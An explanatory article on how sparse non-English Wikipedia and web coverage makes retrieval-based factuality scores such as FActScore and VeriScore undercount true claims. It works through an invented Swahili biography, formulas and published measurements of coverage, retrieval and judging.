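# How thin Wikipedia and web coverage outside English distorts automatic factuality scores

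## How retrieval-backed factuality scoring works

Automatic factuality scoring estimates how much of a language model's written answer is true. Software splits the answer into short statements, looks each one up in a collection of text, and reports the share that the text confirms. People can do the same checking by hand, but it is expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid about four dollars to have each model-written biography checked, and the biographies averaged only 110 to 155 words. The collection of text is usually Wikipedia or web search results, and both hold much more in English than in most other languages. A true statement can therefore go unconfirmed and lower the score.

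### One answer, step by step

Take an invented case. Somebody asks a chatbot in Swahili for the life of Zawadi Mlangali, a Tanzanian novelist who does not exist. The response model (the model under test) writes:

> Zawadi Mlangali alizaliwa Tanga mwaka 1948. Alikuwa mwalimu na mwandishi wa riwaya. Riwaya yake ya kwanza ilitoka mwaka 1979. Alifundisha katika shule moja ya Morogoro kwa miaka kumi.

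A biography might read, in English, "Zawadi Mlangali was born in Tanga in 1948. She was a teacher and a novelist. Her first novel came out in 1979. She taught at a school in Morogoro for ten years." Suppose all of this is right except the date of the novel, which came out in 1981.

A language model with some worked examples in its prompt breaks the text into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. This answer yields six claims. Splitting the text takes some judgment. Min and colleagues had people revise the claims produced by InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, and the revisers split claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

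The retriever then selects evidence for each claim from the reference corpus, which here is a single article, on Mlangali, in Swahili Wikipedia. (The Wikipedia in the language of the answer is called the native edition.) The FActScore retriever picks the five passages that best match the claim, each at most 256 tokens (word fragments) long. A second language model, the judge, receives those passages, the claim and the question "True or False?", and its reply becomes the label.

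| Atomic claim | What the article contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Mlangali was born in Tanga | The same birthplace | Supported |
| Mlangali was born in 1948 | The same year | Supported |
| Mlangali was a teacher | The same occupation | Supported |
| Mlangali was a novelist | The same occupation | Supported |
| Her first novel came out in 1979 | The year 1981 | Unsupported |
| She taught at a school in Morogoro for ten years | Nothing about her schools | Unsupported |

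Four of the answer's six claims have support, so it scores 67%. Its factual precision, the share of its claims that are true, is five out of six, or 83%.

### The FActScore formula

Write $\mathcal{A}_y$ for the list of atomic claims in an answer $y$, and $\mathcal{C}$ for the reference corpus. The score of one answer is

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_y}\mathbb{1}[\,\mathcal{C}\text{ supports }a\,]$$

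where the bracket counts 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. The score of a model $\mathcal{M}$ is the average over a set of prompts $x$, leaving out those the model declined to answer:

$$\text{FActScore}(\mathcal{M})=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[f(\mathcal{M}_x)\mid\mathcal{M}_x\text{ responds}\right]$$

The average score weights every answer equally, whether it contains ten claims or sixty. Refusing hard questions doesn't lower a model's score, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside it.

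By the same definition an answer consisting of a single correct claim would get 100%. The released software therefore includes a penalty for short answers. According to the README by Min (2023), it applies below a threshold γ, by default ten claims or roughly two sentences, and users can switch it off by setting γ to zero. A release note for the FActScore package likens the penalty to the one in BLEU, an older metric for machine translation. In that form the software multiplies the score of an answer with $n$ claims, where $n$ is below γ, by

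$$p=\exp\left(1-\frac{\gamma}{n}\right)$$

For the six claims about Mlangali, $p$ is 0.51, so the score drops from 67% to 34%. *Multilingual hallucination gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) gives the exponent as $(1-\gamma)/n$. That is probably a slip, since an answer with exactly ten claims would then keep 41% of its score while one with eleven would keep all of it. With either exponent, the penalty can halve a score because the answer makes few claims, even if they are all true, so it matters whether a published figure includes it. The package returns the score with and without the penalty.

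Min and colleagues deliberately made the reference corpus $\mathcal{C}$ part of the definition. They argue that the truth of a statement should depend on a source that users trust, because sources sometimes conflict. Under this definition, Mlangali's 67% is accurate as the share of claims that one Swahili article supports, but a reader would be wrong to take it as the share of claims that are true.

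### Wikipedia or the web

By default, the original FActScore uses English Wikipedia as of 1 April 2023, and for each biography its retriever may take passages only from the subject's own article. This keeps out text about namesakes but also excludes relevant evidence in other articles. In the annotated data, for example, a claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul* got an unsupported label because Arbore's article did not mention it, although the article on *Românul* did.

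Anyone scoring answers in another language has to choose a new reference. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) built one from Spanish and Danish Wikipedia articles. Chataigner and colleagues, working with 19 languages, compared answers with each language's own Wikipedia edition, and also translated answers into English and compared those with English Wikipedia.

The other family of methods replaces the fixed corpus with a search engine. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extracts claims much as FActScore does, rewrites vague references such as "he" or "the film", drops claims that seem irrelevant to the question, and checks the rest through Google Search. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both older methods extract everything, including sentences nobody could verify. For example, when a text compared a plant pigment to a superhero's cape, SAFE extracted the comparison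 as a claim to check.

VeriScore keeps only claims about a specific event or state. It sends each claim, word for word, to Google, so a Swahili claim would go in as a Swahili query. The judge then reads the title, snippet and link of up to ten results, without opening the pages. The final score also rewards giving enough information. If $S$ is the number of supported claims, $|C|$ the number of extracted claims and $K$ the median number of claims that models produce in the domain, then

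$$P=\frac{S}{|C|},\qquad R=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

with a score of zero when $S$ is zero. Since $S$ appears in both $P$ and $R$, a true claim that the search fails to confirm can count against the answer twice.

Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VeriFastScore* that checking claims one at a time takes about 60 model calls and searches, and about 100 seconds, for a typical 14-sentence answer. Their faster method, VeriFastScore, uses whole sentences as search queries, pools the snippets (about 186 per answer), and has one fine-tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B, extract and label all the claims in a single pass. It runs 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, and its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 for single answers and 0.94 for whole models. But it was trained on VeriScore's labels, so when VeriScore wrongly marked a true claim unsupported,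 that label went into the training data as if it were correct.

Researchers still use both Wikipedia and web search as references in 2026, sometimes within one paper. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) checks each claim in its biographies against the five most relevant Wikipedia pages, and checks a second benchmark, WildHalu, against Google Search. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scores answers against three sets of evidence: the subject's page alone, the page plus search results, and the page plus linked pages. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore for evaluation, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

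Other recent designs change how much evidence the judge receives. The benchmark *DailyReport* (2026), which grades reports by AI search agents, runs searches, fetches web pages, and also uses the pages a report cites as evidence. *EAVer* (2026) retrieves less evidence. A single agent splits the answer into claims, groups them by the person or thing they concern, and rates its confidence in each claim. It searches only for groups that contain a claim of medium or low confidence and labels the remaining groups from memory, so the agent's own knowledge is the reference corpus for those claims.

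### Two labels or three

The Mlangali table uses two labels, "supported" and "unsupported". A three-way scheme splits "unsupported" into "refuted" and "not enough information". *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) traces the three-way scheme to FEVER, a 2018 fact-checking benchmark.

Consider the claim that Mlangali taught in Morogoro for ten years. If the Swahili article stated that she spent her whole career at a school in Tanga, a judge with three labels should return "refuted". If the article contained nothing about her schools, the right label would be "not enough information". A judge with two labels returns "unsupported" both times, and the score loses the same sixth. Min and colleagues define their label in just this way: "Not-supported" covers claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims on which it has no evidence. (Their human annotators could also mark a claim irrelevant,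 and those claims count against the score as well.)

Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 model-written claims with Google results. The annotators found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. A two-way scheme would merge the last two groups into 144 "unsupported" claims, of which the search results contradicted about 6%. Some of the others were surely false, and some were too vague to check, such as a claim about "a systematic review" that did not identify the review. Song and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell from an unsupported label whether the model made something up.

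They merged the labels anyway because contradictions were rare, and they also found that language models did worse when choosing among three options. Wang and colleagues continue the practice. Their judge assigns three labels, but they merge two of them for the main comparison with SAFE, VeriScore, VeriFastScore and newer methods such as FastFact, DnDScore and VeriFact. Keeping the labels separate would at least allow a range of scores. For Mlangali, the range would run from 67% if the unfound claim is false to 83% if it is true.

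### The assumption that a true claim can be found

Min and colleagues state that their score assumes that whether the reference supports a claim is beyond debate, that all claims matter equally, and that the reference does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source reimplementation, repeats these assumptions. Treating the score as factual precision also requires an assumption that they do not list, which is that for every true claim, the reference contains supporting text, the retriever finds it, and the judge recognises it. The first part of this assumption concerns coverage, the share of true claims for which the reference contains support.

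That assumption was sensible for English biographies. Min and colleagues sampled 183 people who all had Wikipedia pages, and biographies consist largely of the dates, jobs and titles that an encyclopedia records. They also tested the assumption by searching the whole web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about rarely mentioned people. Three were true, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere that was listed on Google Books but missing from her Wikipedia article.

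Three in thirty comes from a small sample, and its exact 95% interval runs from about 2% to 27%. It is also the share of unsupported claims that were true, which differs from the share of true claims that Wikipedia fails to confirm. ChatGPT's score fell to 16% for the rarest people in the study. If a tenth of the unsupported claims about them were true, Wikipedia would have failed to confirm close to a third of ChatGPT's true claims about them. This is a rough estimate from little data, but it suggests that the assumption was already doubtful in English for obscure subjects.

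In the better-known validation of FActScore, the best automatic versions came within two percentage points of the scores from human annotators. But the annotators had also used English Wikipedia, so a gap in its coverage would have distorted both sets of scores in the same way, and comparing them would not have revealed the error.

Some of the human labels were based on what a page left out. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, and found that in seven cases no sentence on the page contradicted the claim. The annotators had read the page and concluded that it would have mentioned the fact if it were true. That inference is fair for a credit in a famous film. An English article's omission is much weaker evidence against another of the seven claims, that the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities.

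## How much reference text exists in different languages

A reader can infer more from an omission in a full article than in a sparse one, and Wikipedia's language editions differ widely in how full their articles are. Wikipedia's *List of Wikipedias* counts 361 editions created by March 2026, 345 of them active. People speak roughly 7,000 languages, so most have no edition. A committee at Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, allows a new edition only if the language has a standard code, differs enough from other languages and has enough fluent users.

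### Article counts and bot-made articles

Article counts are the usual measure of a Wikipedia edition's size, but they are a poor guide to how much it contains. The English edition passed seven million articles in 2025. The second largest edition is in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines with some 20 million speakers. It has about six million articles, roughly twice as many as the German edition.

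Nearly all the Cebuano articles came from bots, programs that edit Wikipedia automatically. A bot can take a database of villages or beetle species, insert each name and a few values into a sentence template, and save the result as an article. It can produce a million articles this way without anyone reading them.

Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, measured how much of each edition consists of such text. They took every edition except the English one and applied cleaning steps that engineers normally reserve for raw web pages. They first deleted characters from scripts that the language does not use. They then removed articles whose text exactly repeated another article's, and finally removed near-duplicates. For near-duplicates they used MinHash, a fast way to estimate how far two texts overlap. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of short text fragments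 in two articles, their overlap is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

and the filter discarded articles for which this value exceeded 0.85.

The three steps together removed 29% of all non-English articles but only 12% of the characters, because the discarded articles were mostly short. Almost all of them were near-duplicates. Some of the largest editions shrank the most, and so did the much smaller edition in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria.

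| Edition | Articles before filtering | Share removed as duplicates | Median article length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cebuano | 6.1 million | 80% | 88 |
| Swedish | 2.6 million | 47% | 42 |
| Dutch | 2.1 million | 35% | 52 |
| Vietnamese | 1.3 million | 58% | 40 |
| Yoruba | 34,000 | almost 60% | 10 |

Tatariya and colleagues compared these losses with an earlier estimate that bots created 99% of Cebuano articles, 90% of those in Waray (another Philippine language) and 68% of Swedish ones. Across editions, the share of articles that MinHash removed correlated with the bot share at 0.63. In Yoruba, by contrast, many of the discarded articles contain only the word *Ìtokasí*, meaning "reference". In Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, 48 pages about different places have the same sentence, which says only that the town is in the Zabzugu municipality.

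Near-duplicates can still be useful for checking facts, though. In the edition in Pangasinan, also spoken in the Philippines, the filter caught articles on Central Visayas, the Ilocos Region and Central Luzon. Their wording is the same, but each gives its own region's population, number of households and area, so a judge could use the Central Visayas article to confirm a claim about how many people live there. An edition that loses 80% of its articles to the filter therefore loses less than 80% of its value as a reference corpus. It can confirm what the template covers, typically location and size, but very little about other subjects, such as a novelist's career.

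A small edition can still be a good one. Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four groups by how much text survived the filters. The best group contains 113 editions in the languages with the fewest digital resources, while Swedish and Vietnamese fell into the third group and Cebuano into the fourth. But a high rank means only that an edition contains little duplication and little foreign script, so an edition with a few hundred careful articles would earn one.

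### Machine-translated articles

The filters are much weaker against machine translation. They did catch the Assamese article on Alexander Fleming, which was mostly a copy of the English article. Translation tools sometimes leave whole sections untranslated, and the leftover English stands out in Assamese, which isn't written in Latin letters. The filters would miss the same leftover text in a Swahili or Yoruba article, since those languages do use Latin letters. They also miss bad translations that are fully in the target language, whatever its script.

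The Greenlandic Wikipedia is in the best of the four groups, yet Wikimedia decided in 2025 to close it because people who did not speak Greenlandic had filled it with faulty machine-made text. Tatariya and colleagues also describe earlier studies of how well Wikipedia text serves human readers. One concluded that non-native speakers had apparently written much of the Yoruba and Twi editions, leaving out the accents that speakers need. Another found that speakers of Creole languages often could not understand sentences from the Wikipedias in their own languages.

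Machine-translated articles can make a factuality score too low or too high. A judge may fail to recognise a true fact in a garbled sentence, or it may accept a false claim because a translation program introduced the same mistake into the article. Article counts include these articles, so a Wikipedia edition that has grown through machine translation looks like a better reference than it is.

### Article length

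Comparing the lengths of articles about the same people is more direct. In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) adapted FActScore to nine languages and asked whether other Wikipedia editions could stand in for the English one. For each of eight languages, they randomly sampled 10,000 people from that language's Wikipedia and kept the 100 longest articles whose subjects also had an English article. They translated these articles into English before counting words, so that differences in grammar would not distort the comparison.

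| Language | Mean words, native article (translated) | Mean words, English article on the same people | Native length as a share of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3,519 | 5,724 | 61% |
| Chinese | 2,879 | 4,938 | 58% |
| French | 3,617 | 6,570 | 55% |
| Arabic | 2,829 | 5,648 | 50% |
| Spanish | 3,354 | 6,896 | 49% |
| Bengali | 2,772 | 5,830 | 48% |
| Korean | 1,521 | 5,144 | 30% |
| Swahili | 866 | 5,003 | 17% |

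Each row compares two articles about the same person, but the people differ from row to row, so the table does not rank the native editions exactly. Shafayat and colleagues describe the people as mostly famous politicians, religious figures, athletes and singers.

The sample strongly favours the native editions because it contains only their longest articles. Even so, the English article was longer on average for all eight languages. Bengali comes out level with Spanish, probably more because of this selection than because the two editions are similar overall. A small community of editors can write a hundred thorough biographies and leave thousands of others as stubs.

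Typical articles are far shorter. The median article has 317 words in German, 227 in Bengali, 114 in Korean and 62 in Swahili, according to length statistics that Tatariya and colleagues compiled. These figures are not strictly comparable with the table because they count words in the original language and cover articles on every subject. A Swahili or Korean word often expresses what takes two or three words in English, but the gap is too wide for grammar to explain. The Swahili median is 62 words, while the average in the hand-picked sample is 866.

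A typical Swahili article is thus probably shorter than the model-written biography it is used to check. It would often fit inside a single retrieved passage, and a better retriever could then find nothing more in it. In the invented case of Zawadi Mlangali, a 62-word article might well give her birthplace, occupation and first novel but leave out the school in Morogoro. Shafayat and colleagues found that scoring errors grew as reference articles got shorter.

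### Which facts the editions contain

Length is still only a stand-in for content. The dataset *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to counting the facts themselves. Its creators started from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia that stores facts as a subject, a property and a value, such as "Zawadi Mlangali, place of birth, Tanga". For each fact, their software searched for the value on the subject's page in every Wikipedia edition that had one. A match could be a sentence, a table cell or a field in an infobox (the summary panel beside an article). The original FActScore also uses only the subject's own page, so the results are fairly directly relevant to that kind of scoring.

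The data come from copies of 316 Wikipedia editions dated 1 November 2025. They cover 1.55 billion distinct facts and 3.01 billion pieces of supporting text. The software found support for 68% of the facts in at least one edition, and for 32% in two or more, so a little over half of the supported facts have support in only one edition. A grader that consults a single Wikipedia can find support for one of those facts only if it uses the right edition.

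A Wikipedia article on a subject may not contain a given fact about it. For 61% of the facts, the subject has pages in at least two editions, nearly twice the share for which two editions contain the fact itself. Shen and colleagues break this gap down by edition size.

| Size of edition | Number of editions | Share of all supporting text | Facts found when the edition links to a page on the subject |
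|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 articles or more | 71 | 84.3% | 79% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 articles | 94 | 12.8% | 58% |
| Under 10,000 articles | 151 | 2.9% | 36% |

The last column averages over editions, so each edition counts equally within its group. Part of the decline comes from the software, which searches for known names and values. In small languages it often lacks the local spelling of a name or doesn't recognise an infobox field. Shen and colleagues estimate its false-negative rate at 17% in the large editions and 36% in the smallest. If that means the share of facts on the page that the software missed, then pages in the large editions contain about 95% of the facts (0.79 divided by 0.83) and those in the smallest about 56% (0.36 divided by 0.64). These corrections are rough, but a considerable gap remains after them.

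English supplies 17.6% of the supporting text, followed by German with 8.0%, French with 7.0%, Spanish with 6.0% and Russian with 5.3%. These five total 43.9%, which agrees with the counts listed for each language. The paper's main text gives 63.4% for the top five, which doesn't match its own detailed table. Shen and colleagues calculate that the text in the 316 editions is spread about as unevenly as if some 19 languages had equal shares and the rest had none.

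Coverage measured with Wikidata facts probably looks better than coverage of the claims in a chatbot's answer would. Wikidata's contributors record birth dates, occupations and coordinates, which the shortest articles also tend to include. Only 9.4% of the 12,114 Wikidata properties in the dataset have more than 10,000 supported facts. Nobody is likely to have entered that a novelist taught at a certain school for ten years, so FactNet's totals would not include that fact as either covered or missing.

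The form of the text also matters. Sentences make up 57.5% of the supporting text, infobox fields 28.4% and table cells 14.1%. When Shen and colleagues restricted a fact-checking system to sentences, its top five results contained 71% of the relevant evidence, down from 83%, and its accuracy in labelling claims fell from 70% to 66%. A reference corpus that keeps only an edition's prose is therefore smaller than the edition itself.

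Infoboxes also make agreement between Wikipedia editions look like stronger evidence than it is, because some draw their values automatically from Wikidata. If ten editions show the same wrong birth year, they may all be copying it from the same Wikidata entry.

### Why local subjects are missing

Editions also differ in the subjects they cover. Among FactNet's facts about subjects with a geographic location, 34% concern Europe and 18% North America, compared with 8% for South Asia and 5% for sub-Saharan Africa. Oceania has 4.7%, nearly as much as sub-Saharan Africa, which has more than twenty times as many people. Men are the subjects of 77% of the facts about people whose gender Wikidata records, and of 81% of such facts with support in the smallest editions.

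The pattern arises partly because volunteers choose their own topics, and many write about what they know. A Korean editor is more likely than an American one to write about a provincial governor in Korea, and will usually do it in Korean. Shafayat and colleagues note that many regional figures, such as local politicians, have no English article. Their length comparison required an English article for every person, so the table above describes people who are already internationally known and leaves out these regional figures.

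Rules on notability and sources narrow the selection further. English Wikipedia generally accepts a subject only if reliable, independent publications have covered it in some depth. Those publications can be in Swahili or exist only on paper, but an editor has to obtain them, read them and persuade other editors that they are reliable. That is easy for a minor British novelist whom several national newspapers have reviewed. For Mlangali, it might mean finding a 1981 issue of a Tanzanian newspaper in a library in Dar es Salaam. Her former pupils' memories would not count as a source, even if they were accurate.

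Each Wikipedia edition sets its own rules, so the Swahili one could accept an article about her when the English one would not. But the Swahili edition has far fewer volunteers to write it, so her biography might exist only in Swahili or not at all. If it exists only in Swahili, a grader that translates the answer and checks it against English Wikipedia will find nothing about her, and if it was never written, no Wikipedia edition will contain the evidence.

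### The web outside Wikipedia

Web search gives access to far more text, but not all of it is independent of Wikipedia. Pew Research Center (2026) lists Wikipedia among the top sources mentioned in Google search results. Where few other pages exist in a language, a search may return the same short article that a Wikipedia-based grader would have used.

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, gives a rough idea of each language's share of the web. English accounts for more than 40% of the pages in recent crawls. Bengali, with well over 200 million speakers, accounts for well under 1%, and Swahili for even less. Neither Common Crawl nor Google's index covers the whole web, and their contents differ, but search engines also have far fewer pages to index in Bengali and Swahili than in English.

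Shares for the smallest languages are less certain because software has to guess the language of each page. Tatariya and colleagues note that a widely used classifier for sorting Common Crawl by language was trained on Wikipedia. If an edition is full of untranslated English or badly translated text, the classifier learns from that. The researchers considered using such a tool to find English text in other editions but decided against it because it misclassified text in some Creoles and pidgins, including Naija, the pidgin spoken in Nigeria. A count that relies on a similar tool could underestimate how much Naija text is on the web.

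Some languages have hardly any web text to search. Tatariya and colleagues list Cherokee, with 1,113 Wikipedia articles, and Cree, with 187, among the languages for which Wikipedia is one of the few public text collections. A grader can still check a claim about a Cherokee subject by searching in English, but then it depends on what outsiders have published.

A good deal of knowledge never reaches an index in any language. Local newspapers may survive only in bound volumes, or as scans that nobody has converted into searchable text. Radio programmes and oral histories need transcription before a text search can find them. Much everyday writing, including obituaries and notices from schools and churches, is in private Facebook or WhatsApp groups, which crawlers can't access. The amount of this material is hard to estimate because people usually measure text by collecting it.

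The response model may still get some of these facts right. Its developers may have trained it on digitised books or licensed archives that a search engine doesn't display, and it can use a fact from a document in one language to answer in another. If that material included a digitised school history, the model could correctly state that Mlangali taught in Morogoro for ten years, but neither Swahili Wikipedia nor Google would have any text to confirm it.

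## How a true claim comes to be marked unsupported

Suppose it is true that Zawadi Mlangali, the invented novelist, taught at a school in Morogoro for ten years. A chatbot writes this in Swahili, and a grader checks the claim against Swahili Wikipedia. The claim can end up marked unsupported at any of four points in this process.

Swahili Wikipedia may have no article about her, or its article may leave out her teaching career. In both cases the reference corpus contains no text that supports the claim, so these are failures of coverage that a better retriever would not fix.

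The other two losses can happen even when the source contains the supporting text. Suppose a long article on Mlangali says she was a teacher at a secondary school in Morogoro from 1972 to 1982, and the chatbot claims that she taught for ten years. The claim uses the verb *alifundisha* ("she taught"), while the article uses the noun *mwalimu* ("teacher") and never includes the words for "ten years". The retriever may rank five passages about her novels higher, so that the judge never receives the right one. Or the judge may receive the right passage but fail to work out that 1972 to 1982 is ten years.

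The grader returns "unsupported" in all four cases, but the fix depends on which one occurred. For example, a larger reference corpus won't help if the judge reads Swahili poorly.

### Cases from real biographies

Vu, Krumdick and colleagues documented losses of this kind in *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (2024). They had GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0 write biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, and hired two native speakers of each language to label the claims against Wikipedia. They then sampled cases where a model judge disagreed with the human labels and read the whole Wikipedia article to find out why.

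One claim, in Spanish, was that critics had attacked V. S. Naipaul for his pessimism. The English article mentions this, but the Spanish one does not. Another, in Arabic, gave Neymar's transfer fee as 222 million euros. The Arabic article includes the figure, but the retriever did not select that passage. A third was that Elizabeth II died on 8 September 2022. The judge, GPT-4, was given an Arabic passage about Buckingham Palace announcing her death on that date, but still rejected the claim.

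Some facts are lost when a page is converted to plain text, before any search begins. The Spanish article on Margaret Court lists her first major title, the Australian championship, in a table of her victories, but the conversion software dropped the table. The grader counts this as a gap in coverage, though a better converter would fix it without any change to the article.

Retrieval can fail only when there is more text than the judge receives, so it is rarely the cause where articles are as short as most Swahili ones. The articles Vu and colleagues used were longer, averaging 15.5 passages in Spanish, 13.0 in Arabic and 12.8 in Bengali, so a retriever that selects five passages omits most of an average article.

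### A formula for the expected score

Four probabilities describe what happens to a true claim. Coverage, $c$, is the chance that the reference corpus contains supporting text. The retrieval rate, $r$, is the chance that the retriever finds that text if it exists. The judge accepts the claim with probability $j$ when it sees the evidence and with probability $g$ when it does not. The judge sees evidence for a share $c \cdot r$ of true claims, so the sensitivity of the pipeline is

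$$se = c\,r\,j+(1-c\,r)\,g$$

Let $\pi$ be the share of an answer's claims that are true, and $sp$ the specificity, the share of false claims that the pipeline labels unsupported. The expected score adds the true claims that get through to the false ones that do:

$$S=\pi\cdot se+(1-\pi)(1-sp)$$

Now take invented answers in two languages that are equally good. In both, 90% of the claims are true and the pipeline rejects 95% of the false ones, so $\pi=0.9$ and $sp=0.95$. In the first language $c$, $r$, $j$ and $g$ are 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.1. In the second they are 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1. For every 1,000 claims, this happens:

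| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 900 | 900 |
| True claims with support in the corpus | 855 | 450 |
| True claims whose support the retriever finds | 770 | 360 |
| True claims the judge accepts on that evidence | 731 | 324 |
| True claims the judge accepts without evidence | 13 | 54 |
| False claims the judge accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Total labelled supported | 749 | 383 |

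The scores are about 0.75 and 0.38, although the correct score for both answers is 0.90. Most of the difference comes from coverage. With coverage $c$ at 0.5, a retriever and a judge that missed nothing would raise the second score only to 0.50. Raising coverage to 0.95 while keeping the weaker retriever and judge would raise it to 0.64.

Raw error counts can make a bad retriever look better than it is. In the second language, the retriever misses a fifth of the available facts, compared with a tenth in the first. Yet it loses about the same number of claims, 90 compared with 86, because so few claims in the second language have support. Comparing retrievers therefore requires dividing the number of lost claims by the number for which support exists.

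This may partly explain an odd result in Vu and colleagues' sample. They sorted 60 disagreements per language between Gemini Pro and the human annotators by cause, and attributed 18 to the retriever in Spanish but only 7 in Arabic and 8 in Bengali. Spanish articles are also longer, which gives a retriever more chances to pick the wrong passages.

The term $g$ is above zero because the judge is a language model and sometimes answers from what it learned in training. If it always followed its instructions, it would reject every claim for which it saw no support, and $g$ would be zero. The human annotators marked the Naipaul claim unsupported because the Spanish article had nothing on it, while Gemini Pro accepted it. Hardly any model would recall Mlangali's years in Morogoro, so $g$ is probably much lower for local subjects than for a Nobel laureate.

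If $g$ were 0.5 in the second language, the score would rise to about 0.60. That is closer to the truth, but the score would no longer measure what the reference supports. A judge that relies on its memory will also accept false claims that match it, so $sp$ would probably fall as $g$ rose, and some of the gain would be spurious.

The formula also simplifies by using the same $g$ whether the judge receives no passages or five passages about the right person that lack the fact. A real judge may well treat these cases differently.

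### Errors in extracting the claims

The formula starts from a finished list of claims. Mistakes made earlier, when the answer is split into claims, can turn a true statement into a false or uncheckable one. Vu and colleagues sampled 200 sentences from the biographies in each language, had three models split them into claims, and counted the errors.

| Errors per sentence | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
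|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 7B, fine-tuned for the task | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Only some of these errors lower the score. A duplicated claim just counts twice, and a claim that has lost a detail is often easier to confirm. The damage comes when the model changes a claim's content, for example from "he played for Real Madrid" to "he played for Real Betis". Even if the retriever and the judge then work perfectly, the answer loses a point for a claim it didn't contain. GPT-3.5 made no such errors in Spanish, 10 in Arabic and 19 in Bengali.

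A true claim can also be marked unsupported because it is too vague. In a pilot test, one sentence was about a footballer who moved to Olympique Alès, a small French club, but one of Gemini Pro's Arabic claims was just "He moved to Olympique", which could mean any of several clubs.

Training seems to fix much of this. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma, a small open model from Google, on 42,000 sentences with their claims. It then did slightly better in Bengali than in Spanish, though GPT-4 was still more accurate than Gemma in all three languages.

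### Retrievers by language

A retriever can be tested on its own only if the reference contains the same facts in every language. Vu and colleagues therefore ran the English claims and articles from the original FActScore data through Google Translate. They then compared two kinds of retriever. An embedding model turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. BM25, a much older method, counts the words that a claim and a passage share, giving more weight to rare ones. The table gives Recall@5, the percentage of relevant passages that appear among the retriever's first five, for six of the nine languages.

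| Language | Embedding model (DistilUSE) | Embedding model (MiniLM) | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.7 | 65.8 | 67.0 |
| Spanish | 66.1 | 63.8 | 66.3 |
| Chinese | 64.7 | 63.8 | 59.3 |
| Arabic | 63.4 | 60.9 | 62.8 |
| Hindi | 61.5 | 61.4 | 64.7 |
| Bengali | 51.2 | 54.7 | 61.8 |

The first embedding model's Recall@5 drops by 16.5 points from English to Bengali, and BM25's drops by about 5. BM25 does worst in Chinese, probably because written Chinese does not separate words with spaces. $r$ could be higher than these Recall@5 figures because several passages may support the same claim and the judge needs only one of them.

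Both embedding models are several years old, but newer ones do not always do better than BM25. In *The Multilingual Curse at the Retrieval Layer*, Alemneh, Mekonnen and de Rijke (2026) tested five recent multilingual embedding models in Amharic, a language with over 58 million speakers. They used 68,000 pairs of a query and its matching passage, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. Their main measure, MRR@10, gives a query 1 point if the right passage ranks first, a half if second, a third if third, and so on, with nothing if it falls outside the first ten.

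BM25 averaged 0.612 and beat four of the five embedding models, whose scores ranged from 0.448 to 0.653. The researchers' own retriever, built from an Amharic-only language model, scored 0.803 with about a fifth of the parameters of the best multilingual model. The weakness therefore lies largely in what the multilingual models learned rather than in the Amharic language itself. However, many of the queries are news headlines, which probably share more words with their articles than a chatbot's claims would.

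Shared wording may also have kept BM25's drop in Bengali small. Google Translate probably rendered a given English word the same way in the claim and in the article, which makes word-matching easy. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used human translators instead. It took 93 health documents from the World Health Organization and 848 claims about them, in English and ten African languages, and tested how well retrievers found the sentences within a document that bear on a claim. The measure, nDCG@3, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant sentences rank near the top of the first three results.

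BM25 scored 0.781 in English and averaged 0.381 in the African languages, with 0.514 in Swahili and 0.223 in Yoruba. The best embedding model for the African languages, AfriE5, averaged 0.407. Keyword search lost as much here as the embedding models did. In a second part of the dataset, annotators wrote the claims directly in each language from native Wikipedia and news articles. BM25's African average rose to 0.542 there, against 0.751 in English, and its score in Shona was higher than in English. Annotators who write a claim while looking at an article tend to reuse its words. Chatbot answers aren't written this way, so the result on the health documents may be a better guide to retrieval for real answers.

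### Judges that have the evidence

A judge can mislabel a claim even when it is given the right passage, and its mistakes are difficult to separate from the retriever's. Vu and colleagues used translation as one way to separate them. They scored Bengali biographies with Gemini Pro as the judge and compared its labels with those of people who had used the same Wikipedia page, so that gaps in the page affected both alike. For biographies that Gemini had written, the judge agreed with the people on 71.9% of claims. Agreement rose to 79.5% when the researchers translated the claims and the page into English before retrieval, but was 70.3% when they retrieved in Bengali and translated afterwards.

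In the last arrangement, the judge worked in English but did no better, so the retriever seems to have been the problem. The result is less clear for biographies by GPT-4. Translating first made almost no difference (70.1% against 70.6%), and translating after retrieval lowered agreement to 65.0%.

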